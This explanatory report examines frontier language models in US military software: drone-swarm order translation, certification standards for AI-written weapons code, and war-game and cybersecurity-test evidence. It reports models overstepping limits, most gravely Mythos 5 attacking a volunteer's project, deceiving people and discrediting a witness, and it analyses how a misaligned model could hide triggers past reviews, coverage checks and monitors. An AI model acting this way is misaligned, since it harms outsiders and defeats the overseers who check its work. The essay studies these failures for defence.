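If a frontier model ran inside the Army's version, it would run alongside software that aims and fires weapons, which is much closer to a weapon than Claude got in Maven. Pentagon policy is also more lenient towards some defensive weapons than towards offensive ones. But short-range interceptors built to hit small drones are a bad tool for seizing control. A misaligned model could let an attack through or shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it could not hold territory with them.

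### The 2026 swarm competition

On 13 January 2026 the DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues the work of Replicator, opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards. It was for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can execute (DIU, 2026). A drone now usually needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Group, wanted people to state in plain language the effect they want, its timing and its limits, instead of working through menus.

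According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), entries for the DIU's drone-swarm competition closed on 25 January, companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection, and harder stages would follow over six months. Companies that failed a stage were eliminated, and the DIU promised quick follow-on contracts to those that performed. Next Gen Defense adds that the swarms had to combine data across the whole fleet and stay within limits set by the operator.

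The software has to work when jamming or terrain cuts communications, and it may eventually have to run on local hardware with no access to the cloud. It must also show operators accurately whether they are still in contact, so that nobody assumes they have control when they do not. The OpenAI researcher who doubted that a cloud model could power a killer drone had a fair point about current deployments, but an orchestrator that runs locally would remove the dependence on the cloud.

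Public information about OpenAI's part comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had partnered with two of the defence technology companies the Pentagon had selected. Two of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

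The competition has not produced public results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November, well after the planned six months, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results at the end. So there are no public figures for how often any entrant's software misunderstood an order, which matters most here.

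### One order, translated four ways wrong

The anonymous account distinguishes translation from targeting. An invented order tests whether that distinction holds. At 14:00 a commander says: "Drones one to six, search the valley north of the road for the next fifteen minutes. Keep out of the village. Attack missile launchers and nothing else." A friendly unit with its own rocket launchers is due in the valley at 14:30.

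Lattice lets customers define their own task types. Suppose this unit has defined one for search and attack, with fields borrowed from the standard tasks plus a field for the type of target. For each field, the table shows what the model should write and one plausible mistake.

| Field | Correct entry | Wrong entry | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Valley north of the road | The next valley along | The launcher escapes, and the drones hunt where nobody expects them |
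| Village | Keep-out zone | Keep-in zone | The drones may search and attack inside the village |
| Expiry | 14:15 | 14:50 | The drones are still hunting launchers when the friendly unit arrives |
| Target type | Missile launcher | Vehicle | A farmer's truck becomes a permitted target |

All of these mistakes are plausible. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike over a noisy radio. In Lattice's area search, a zone consists of a reference to a shape on the map and a label, and changing only the label can turn a keep-in zone into a keep-out zone. The object names that have icons in Lattice include "vehicle", "unknown vehicle" and the American HIMARS rocket launcher, but no general term for a missile launcher. Developers can add their own terms, but a translator that lacked the right one might label the target "vehicle".

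In this example, the model's translation sets the criteria other software uses to search for targets. The farmer's truck would therefore be at risk even if Bloomberg's sources were right on every point, and even though the model receives no drone video, controls no weapon and has no authority over targets. The expiry field is especially important because a cancellation can't reach a drone that has lost its link, so the time limit may be the only thing that ends the search.

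Some orders are incomplete before any model processes them. The guidance to companies includes a sample order that tells drones to hold position and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo." The speaker has not defined a threat or what the drones should do if one crosses, and if the software doesn't ask, the translator will fill that in. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army's research centre, argues that this dependence on ordinary language is the main bottleneck for safe and reliable AI agents. Unlike programming languages, which people designed for instructing machines, natural language evolved among early humans for other purposes. The argument seems right for an order like this one, though asking the speaker "What counts as a threat?" would solve much of the problem when there is time.

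Accounts of the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment differ on who chose the targets. In January the Pentagon released a video of the test, in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

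### Which checks catch a wrong task

Anduril tells developers to compare each custom task with its schema, a template that fixes which fields exist and what kind of value each one takes. This check catches a missing time or a word where a number belongs. It catches none of the four mistakes in the table, because 14:50 is just as well formed as 14:15. (In Anduril's sample program, a missing template file produces a message and the program carries on without the check. That is fine in a tutorial, and somebody will probably copy it.)

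The drone checks only whether it can carry out a task. A drone with a half-hour battery might reject a fifty-minute search, but that would be luck, because a drone that can fly for two hours would accept it.

Fixed limits work better. Before the operation, staff could mark the village as a permanent no-attack zone, cap any permission to attack at thirty minutes, and list the target types that the lawyers have approved. A small separate program, called a runtime monitor, would then block any task from the translator that broke those limits. It would stop three of the four mistakes. It would miss the wrong valley if both valleys were inside the area of operations, and it would allow a twenty-five-minute search when the commander had asked for fifteen. The limits cover only what is always forbidden, so the monitor can't catch a permitted task that differs from what a particular commander wanted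 at the time.

The commander is the obvious person to catch such an error. Soldiers already repeat radio orders back to the sender, and the software could do the same by drawing the zones on a map, showing the expiry time and target type, and waiting for the commander to confirm. Ordinary code should build this display directly from the task, because a read-back written by the language model could repeat "fifteen minutes" while the task contains fifty. Most commanders would notice the wrong valley on a map, but fewer would notice the wrong target type in small print on the twentieth order of the hour.

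As with Maven's target lists, having a second company's model do the same job could reveal many errors, but not a mistaken "fifty" that was already in the speech-to-text transcript both models used.

### If the mistranslation were deliberate

Any single bad entry from a misaligned translator would look like a mishearing. Over time, though, the translator would be easier to catch than a misaligned adviser in Maven, provided that the unit keeps its recordings, because staff could compare each task with what the commander said. They could run a month of recorded orders through a different model and look at the disagreements. Accidental errors should go in both directions, making some searches too long and others too short. If the translator's errors kept making the time longer and the target type broader, that pattern would need an explanation.

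A model that only translates spoken orders also has little information, and it acts only when someone speaks. If designers give it just the order and a list of named places, it cannot account for friendly launchers due at 14:30. When its tasks expire, the drones land.

Most of these protections weaken if the model goes from translating orders to planning. The competition asks for software that splits an order among several kinds of vehicle and changes the plan as new information comes in, even when it can't reach a human. A model doing this needs the whole map and issues new tasks without anyone speaking. According to public accounts, OpenAI's model doesn't do this work, and another part of each company's product does. It is unclear how firmly the entrants enforce that separation. One way would be to let the model draft tasks but give it no credentials to send them, so that only an operator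 could send them by pressing a button. Every task in Lattice would then have a person as its author, and a task sent directly by the model would fail.

### Other language models near autonomy software

Researchers have been building translators of this kind for a while, mostly for peaceful uses. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes Word2Wave, from the University of Florida, and OceanChat, from Georgia Tech and the University of Notre Dame, which convert spoken or written instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used language-model agents to plan drone flights, beginning with the idea of search-and-rescue missions that comply with regional regulations. Trained experts now make every decision in such plans. The laboratory expects this to become impractical when there are hundreds or thousands of flights to plan, and military swarms have the same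 staffing problem.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, announced in May 2025 that it would build headsets for soldiers with Anduril. One stated purpose is to make autonomous vehicles easier to control, and the headsets use battlefield data from Lattice. A soldier wearing one could give the kind of spoken order described above, with less time than a commander at a desk to read a confirmation. It is unclear how much of the control would pass through a language model.

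Thunderforge is much further removed from the weapon. In March 2025 the DIU gave Scale AI a prototype contract for AI agents that help military staffs write and test campaign plans. Anduril and Microsoft joined as partners, and the first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. It is unclear how much either command relies on it now. A bad assumption in a campaign plan could shape thousands of later orders, whereas a mistranslated sentence affects six drones for under an hour. But staff officers normally have days or weeks to argue over a plan and can ask for the reasoning behind it.

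## AI-written code in weapons software

Code that a model writes for a weapon keeps doing the same thing until somebody replaces it, unlike a mistranslated order, which expires. The programmers, testers and certifiers who handle the code before it reaches a military unit are best placed to find anything in it that nobody asked for.

The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code in weapons software are in Instruction 8430.01, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The Instruction covers nearly all military software, including what contractors develop for the Pentagon, and one paragraph covers the use of AI to write code.

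### What the Instruction requires

The Instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", much as programmers treat data typed in by a stranger, which a program must check before acting on it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. All code from AI tools, including scripts and automated tests, must go through the "same or similar" review and security testing as code that people write. Developers stay accountable for all AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this as a hint that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly.

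Each project must also record which models and versions it used to write or test its software, along with any significant datasets. This may be the most useful of the rules against a misaligned model. If someone discovered in 2028 that a model from 2026 had a hidden aim, each programme could check its records to see whether it had used that version. But a project could probably comply by listing its models without marking which lines each one wrote, and reviewers would then have to re-examine all of its software.

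The Instruction also requires the build, the process that turns source code into the program a machine runs, to be automated, observable and protected against tampering. The build must produce a verifiable record of where the software and its components came from.

### What it leaves open

The Instruction's glossary does not define "AI-generated" or "safety-critical". If a programmer accepts a model's suggestion and rewrites half of it, the team has to decide for itself whether the result still needs the special approval.

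The AI rules don't require a second reviewer, so the developer who prompted the model could also approve the change. There is no limit on how much code one person may approve in a day, and no rule on whether a reviewer may rely on another model's summary. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon working group's guidance for software teams, advises programmes to decide which approvals must come from government staff and which can come from contractors, because the Instruction doesn't specify this.

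Reviewers must look for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licensing problems, all of which can happen by accident. A reviewer looking for bugs might find a function that somebody hid on purpose, but a well-hidden function would sit in tidy code that passes its tests, where such a reviewer spends the least time.

Software funded from research and prototyping budgets is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Drone software often starts as a prototype, when nobody has to record which model wrote the code, and the Instruction has no procedure for dealing with that code later. The services and agencies can also request exceptions, but the Instruction gives no criteria for them.

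Its references include neither DO-178C nor MIL-STD-882E, the standards that engineers have long used to decide how thoroughly to check software that could kill someone. A weapons programme will probably take its definition of "safety-critical" from these standards.

### DO-178C: tracing code to requirements

Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published DO-178C, the current version of their standard for software that runs on aircraft, in December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, accepts it as one way to show that an aircraft's software meets the rules but doesn't require it, according to *AC 20-115D*. Military aircraft generally fall outside the FAA's certification process, though defence programmes often adopt the standard for their avionics.

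DO-178C sorts software into five levels by what a failure could do, from level A, where it could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The aim is confidence in the software "proportional to its safety impact", according to Jama Software's vendor guide *What Is DO-178C?*, so the number of checks increases towards level A.

Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace code back to a requirement. The second trace is more useful against a misaligned programmer, because a hidden function serves no requirement and its author would have to disguise it as part of code that does.

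For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the checking, which it calls independence. A tool can sometimes replace the second person, but engineers then need a reason to trust it. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* explains that the tool must reach one of five qualification levels, depending on its role and the software's level. A tool whose output becomes part of the flying software could insert an error. A checking tool could only miss one, but that matters more if the team uses its results to justify skipping another check.

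Qualifying a tool means, roughly, specifying what it should do and producing evidence that it does so. It is hard to see how anyone could do that at the strictest level for a frontier model, whose output can change from one request to the next. But a project needs to qualify a tool only if it relies on the tool's output without the usual verification. Level A software can therefore include AI-written code, just as it can include a new employee's code, if the project checks it in full. If a model also takes over some of the checking, the project may need to qualify it.

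### Four tests for a release rule

Level A software must meet a testing standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a drone may release its weapon if A and (B or C), where A is the operator's consent, B is a match from the camera and C is a match from the radar. Each condition can be true (1) or false (0), so there are eight combinations. The table lists them in the order A, B, C, so 110 means that the operator has consented, the camera has a match and the radar does not.

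| Inputs | Correct rule: A and (B or C) | Faulty rule: (A and B) or C | Among the four tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Hold | Hold | No |
| 001 | Hold | Release | No |
| 010 | Hold | Hold | Yes |
| 011 | Hold | Release | No |
| 100 | Hold | Hold | Yes |
| 101 | Release | Release | Yes |
| 110 | Release | Release | Yes |
| 111 | Release | Release | No |

To satisfy MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Inputs 110 and 010 differ only in the operator's consent, and the outcome switches from release to hold. Inputs 110 and 100 isolate the camera in the same way, and 101 and 100 isolate the radar, so four tests are enough. A team would simply run all eight combinations of three conditions, but a rule with ten conditions has 1,024, and MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*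 (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives certifiers a five-step method for checking a coverage claim without a special tool.

Leaving out the brackets produces the faulty rule in the table, because most programming languages group "and" before "or". The faulty code passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it, so a coverage tool would report 100%. Yet a drone running this code releases its weapon whenever the radar has a match, even without the operator's consent.

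Swapping 010 for 001 would give another set of four tests that satisfies MC/DC and catches the error. A good tester would probably catch it anyway, because under DO-178C testers derive tests from requirements. A requirement such as "never release without consent" should prompt someone to switch consent off and everything else on, which is input 011. Coverage measures how thoroughly those tests exercise the code's structure, but it can't show that the requirements were complete or that the tests were the right ones.

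MC/DC offers some protection against unrequested functions. If a model added a separate instruction to release the weapon after a certain date, no requirement would mention it, so no requirement-based test would set that date. The coverage report would show a decision that never came out true, which somebody would have to explain. Full coverage is therefore decent evidence against a crude hidden trigger.

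Code coverage is a much weaker check when the unwanted behaviour is in the data. Suppose the drone corrects its coordinates using a table with one entry for each map square, and one entry is 300 metres off. The same code reads every entry, so a few tests can cover all of it without using the bad entry. DO-178C requires separate checks on some data files of this kind, and those checks would have to find the error.

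Coverage also loses much of its value if the same model writes both the code and the tests, because a common-cause failure could then affect both. The model could include a test that exercises the hidden trigger under an innocent name, and the gap in the coverage report would disappear. Developers have a financial reason to let the model write the tests. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

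The Instruction treats AI-written tests as code that needs review. But Code.mil warns that reading through hundreds of them doesn't give meaningful assurance, and suggests measuring them instead. One measure is the mutation score, for which a tool makes small changes to the code, such as moving the brackets in the release rule, and counts how often the tests fail. The four tests above would still pass after that change, so the team would know to add a fifth.

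### MIL-STD-882E: the same model with different ratings

The main military standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The current version is a revision called Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and it has no guidance on AI. A successor has been in development since at least 2024, when a working group had counted 62 gaps.

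For hardware, engineers estimate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The standard rejects that method for software because one program's past failures are little help in predicting the next program's. Instead, it combines severity with a control category, which describes how directly the software controls something dangerous, to give a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5. The index determines the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs.

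The table shows what happens to a language model in four positions when the possible accident is catastrophic, which includes any accident that causes a death. Assigning a category to each position requires judgement.

| What the model does | Control category | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises reports for an officer who has other evidence | 4, influential | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety |
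| Drafts a drone's task, which an operator must send | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| Sends tasks itself, with an independent monitor that has time to stop them | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| Sends tasks itself, and nothing can stop them in time | 1, autonomous | 1 | The same as for category 2 |

The standard requires an analysis of the code only at index 1. The code of a program that gives advice, or drafts orders for an operator to send, can go unread. This matters less for a language model, because an engineer learns very little from reading its code. The model's behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters that nobody can read line by line. At index 1, the standard therefore requires an analysis that engineers don't know how to do for this kind of software.

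That isn't a ban. If a team skips required work at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for someone senior to accept the risk.

A tool can also change category even if its software stays the same. Category 4 assumes that nobody needs the software's output to avoid an accident. If officers count on a program to flag outdated intelligence, as some reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike, a missed flag can cause an accident, and the program looks more like category 2. Whoever assigns the category has to know how people use the tool, which may change after it enters service.

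The fifth category, "no safety impact", requires no safety analysis. The Department of Defense defined it so narrowly that it excludes even software that only carries safety-significant data from one place to another. A program that copies target coordinates between databases therefore shouldn't qualify.

### Code outside the certified core

Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineer who founded the service's first all-active-duty software team, argues in *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (2025) that AI coding should start with software that isn't safety-critical. He says every major weapon system has problems that don't involve safety-critical code, including supply chains, training and the analysis of past missions. He also wants sealed-off areas on aircraft and other platforms where new programs can read live mission data but can't write to the systems that produce it.

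This is a sensible way to avoid accidents, and the read-only rule would be a real barrier. But a misaligned model could change what a weapon hits without touching the release rule. It could alter a planning tool that produces the file of keep-out zones, or a data pipeline that carries the coordinates. The certified code could then check the operator's consent correctly and still send the weapon to the wrong place.

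Build systems and test generators are even easier to overlook. They run on developers' computers and aren't installed on the weapon, so a study of the weapon's hazards may not include them. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why leaving them out is a mistake. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a hidden function to other programs it processes and passes the alteration on to new versions of itself. The hidden function would then remain even if every line of source code were clean. Thompson concluded that checking source code can't protect people from untrusted tools.

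The build history that the Instruction requires would show which compiler a project used and whether anyone had tampered with the files since, but not whether the compiler itself had been compromised. To check for that, engineers can build the program with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, or test the finished program on the real hardware. At level A, DO-178C also requires extra checks on machine code that engineers can't trace directly to source code.

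The text files that contain an AI agent's instructions are a newer weak point. Code.mil treats them as possible routes for an attack and tells teams to restrict who can edit them. This restriction offers little protection if an agent can edit its own instructions or those of the agent that reviews its work.

The Instruction also tells programmes to reuse each other's components and approving officials to accept existing evidence instead of repeating assessments. This saves money, but a flaw missed in one review could reach every drone that uses the component. A catastrophe would require large numbers of weapons, and an AI model that writes code therefore comes closer to meeting that condition than one that gives advice.

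### How good the code is, and who uses it

Code.mil relies on two pieces of research from 2025. GitClear, a company that analyses large collections of code, found more duplicated code and falling quality as AI tools spread, which the working group blames on thin oversight. Google's DORA research team found that quality correlated with how teams designed their oversight, not with how much AI they used. Both findings are correlations, and careless organisations may write worse code with or without AI. Coding models have also improved a great deal since then. Duplication matters for weapons software because a reviewer who fixes a fault in one place can miss the copy elsewhere.

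Lavelle is enthusiastic about AI coding, but in June 2025 he judged that AI models probably introduced more security vulnerabilities than the average human programmer. That spring, an aviator had asked him for a tool to plan anti-submarine flights. He had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write it, and just over three and a half hours later he sent back a working application of more than 5,000 lines, none written by a person. He ran thirty end-to-end tests before he trusted it, and estimated that a version written without AI would have needed five.

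Fewer accidental faults would make AI-written code safer but would not necessarily make deliberate flaws easier to catch. A deliberate flaw would stand out more among fewer accidental ones, but reviewers who rarely find faults tend to check less carefully.

Defence contractors don't appear to publish how much of their weapons code AI writes. The Code.mil guidance is the best public sign of how AI is being used in military software teams, including the nearly 50 "software factories" where the services build their own programs. It also addresses the officials who oversee contractors' use of AI. According to the working group, governance can't keep pace with teams' adoption of AI.

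The group rates an agent's freedom on each task from 0, where it only makes suggestions, to 5, where it merges and deploys code by itself. The group recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use, says teams that handle more sensitive data should start at 0 or 1, and almost never recommends 5.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines a related problem, how the Pentagon buys AI. Lugo and Davis took an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's preferred route for buying software. The rules gave weak or no guidance on tracing models, retraining them and detecting drift in their performance. The documents they studied predate Instruction 8430.01, which partly fills the gap on tracing by requiring records of the models that write code.

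### Whether reviewers can keep up

Certification arguably makes writing code the hardest of the three routes to a weapon. To get an unwanted function into level A fire-control software, a model would have to attach it to a genuine requirement, get it past an independent reviewer and keep it out of the coverage report. The function would then have to work in a war that the model couldn't observe, possibly on hardware that had since changed. The code would also stay in the archive, where investigators could find it years later, whereas a misaligned model acting as an adviser could abandon a scheme when officers started asking questions.

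The opposing argument is that AI can produce code faster than people can review it. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, Lavelle's application would take 25 hours to read, about seven times as long as it took to produce. He mentions tests, quality-checking tools and second opinions from other models, but not a line-by-line reading. Code.mil expects human review to become the bottleneck, and calls approval by overloaded reviewers "compliance theater". The Instruction adds to the pressure by telling teams to release software often and test it continuously instead of treating testing as a final gate.

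The volume of AI-written code seems a smaller threat to the code closest to the weapon, because a release rule is short enough for several people to read. Engineers can even prove some properties of a small program mathematically. But the certified core also requires slow and expensive paperwork, and a programme manager under pressure could ask one model to write the requirements, the code, the tests and the first review. Each document might look complete, and the trace from requirement to test would have no gaps, even though the same model had written everything.

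Programmes could prevent this by having people write the tests for anything that can release a weapon, or at least by having a different company's model write them. They could also measure how well their reviews work by planting faults, such as the missing brackets, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The Instruction requires reviews of AI-written code but does not require programmes to measure how well the reviewers do.

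## How frontier models have behaved in war games and live tests

Code reviews, read-backs and second models can catch an AI model doing something its operators did not want. How much these checks matter depends on how often this happens when models can use force or reach real systems. The evidence on force comes from simulated wars. Newer evidence on real systems emerged by accident in 2026, when models taking cybersecurity tests attacked people and companies outside the tests.

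### Simulated wars before 2026

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model lead eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every nation chose actions from a list ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to behave as an assistant. This is a reason for caution about the Pentagon's demand for models that rarely refuse, although such models would still differ greatly from one without assistant training.

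Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how language models and national security experts responded to a US–China crisis scenario. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and the models could not represent real differences between opponents.

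### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London then ran a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public statement of intent and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

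No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they lowered the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models did not treat the first use of nuclear weapons as a special barrier, though full strategic attacks were rare. They also signalled peace while preparing to attack. The game's design encouraged this by separating statements from actions, and a human leader might well do the same. This behaviour shows that the models can deceive an opponent, but not that they want to deceive an operator.

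Deadlines changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2 won six games and lost six overall, so it must have played four open-ended games and eight with a deadline, few enough that a couple of different outcomes would have changed its percentages noticeably. Still, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 passive and missed that it would use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out.

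US policy keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, so no American model is in the position these games imagined.

### Civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the choice of targets, which is closer to Maven's work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose civilian targets, which breaks the law-of-war principle of distinction, under which attackers may aim only at military objectives. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those figures equal 5 and 20 out of 30, so they probably show the share of simulations with at least one breach, not the share of a model's strikes that were illegal.

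Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If so, replacing Claude in Maven could change the advice officers get even if the software runs just as smoothly.

Drinkall also scored the civilian casualties each model would tolerate, using a measure adapted from military doctrine. The average rose from early to late in the simulations, from 16.5 to 27.7. A single-question test would miss this increase, which matters most in a long campaign.

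*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and each scenario annotated by experts in military law. The small models designed for battlefield hardware broke the law at rates approaching 70%, while the strongest closed models mostly complied. Compressing a model to fit on weaker chips made its decisions much worse, and so did withholding part of the intelligence. Having a model write out its reasoning first reduced violations. A drone-swarm controller that has to work without the cloud would probably need a small or compressed model, and those are the kinds that did worst.

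### Objections to the war games

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from other researchers who run such simulations. Payne says the earlier military studies typically used one-off decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation and learning, though this describes Rivera and colleagues' fourteen-day game poorly. Li and colleagues say earlier benchmarks often assume perfect information, set no firm legal limits, and rely on video games or invented scenarios. They think these faults make the models look better than they would be in combat.

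Drinkall doesn't claim that the models can be compared against a correct answer, or that results for public models predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. Payne considers simulations useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Of these studies, only Lamparth and colleagues' tested people on the same crisis as the models.

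A model that launches missiles while playing the leader of a threatened superpower is doing what the researchers asked it to do. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and a player who withdraws does not usually win. People might also use imaginary warheads more readily than real ones. So escalation in a game is evidence about a model's judgement and the advice it might give in a crisis, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model would disobey.

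*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a policy memo by Solomon, a Stanford student, proposes suspending any military language model that fails escalation tests in simulated crises. This would screen out some models with bad judgement but would work less well on a model that recognised the test. None of these games could reveal a model turning on its own side, because it could attack only imaginary enemies.

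### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The cybersecurity tests gave models a chance to do something their operators had not allowed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents found by searching 141,006 test runs, and in August it found a fourth. In each, it had asked a Claude model to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Nobody had specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

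In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon the task.

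Anthropic first attributed the incident to the models thinking the targets were part of the exercise, but it no longer accepted this explanation in its September assessment. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task, those copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. The researchers also replayed the incident with edits that made it more obvious that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

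Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies, and no attempt to hide. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it has also given the outside evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation.

These models steered towards an outcome for between 10 and 34 hours and worked around obstacles, which meets the earlier definition of having an aim. The testers had set that aim, but the models were misaligned in what they would do to other people to achieve it. A military equivalent would be a model that a commander has told to destroy every launcher in a valley, and that concludes the no-attack zone around a village is left over from a training exercise. Armed forces train on the same software they fight with, so a model could find many pretexts for that conclusion.

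### The attack on an open-source project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It also turned off the cyber safeguards and did not tell the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

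In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. It also tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The model then tried to hide what it had done and used another fake account to discredit Demir. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team had spotted the problem on 28 July through unusual data transfers out of its systems.

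This case is more worrying than Anthropic's four cases because Mythos 5 deceived people who stood in its way. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. The model was still trying to solve the exercise, and nothing suggests that it had another goal. But a model with a hidden plan would need the same skills, including inventing allies and attacking a witness's credibility.

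AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident and told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that AISI's own test design had partly enabled it. Both points are fair, and a model inside a military network would normally face more barriers, but soldiers also give incomplete instructions.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. AI agents on long tasks periodically receive a summary of their earlier work so they can continue when the full record gets too long. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue and simulated the responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

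After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such limits would normally appear in a model's main instructions, not in a summary of its past work, so the result may overstate how often it would ignore a commander. Still, a 12% failure rate would be far too high for a no-strike list.

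Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this replay, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This is a concern for any military that tests a model by asking it legal questions, because the model could correctly answer that a school is off limits and, after twenty hours of trying to finish a task, act as if it were a legitimate target.

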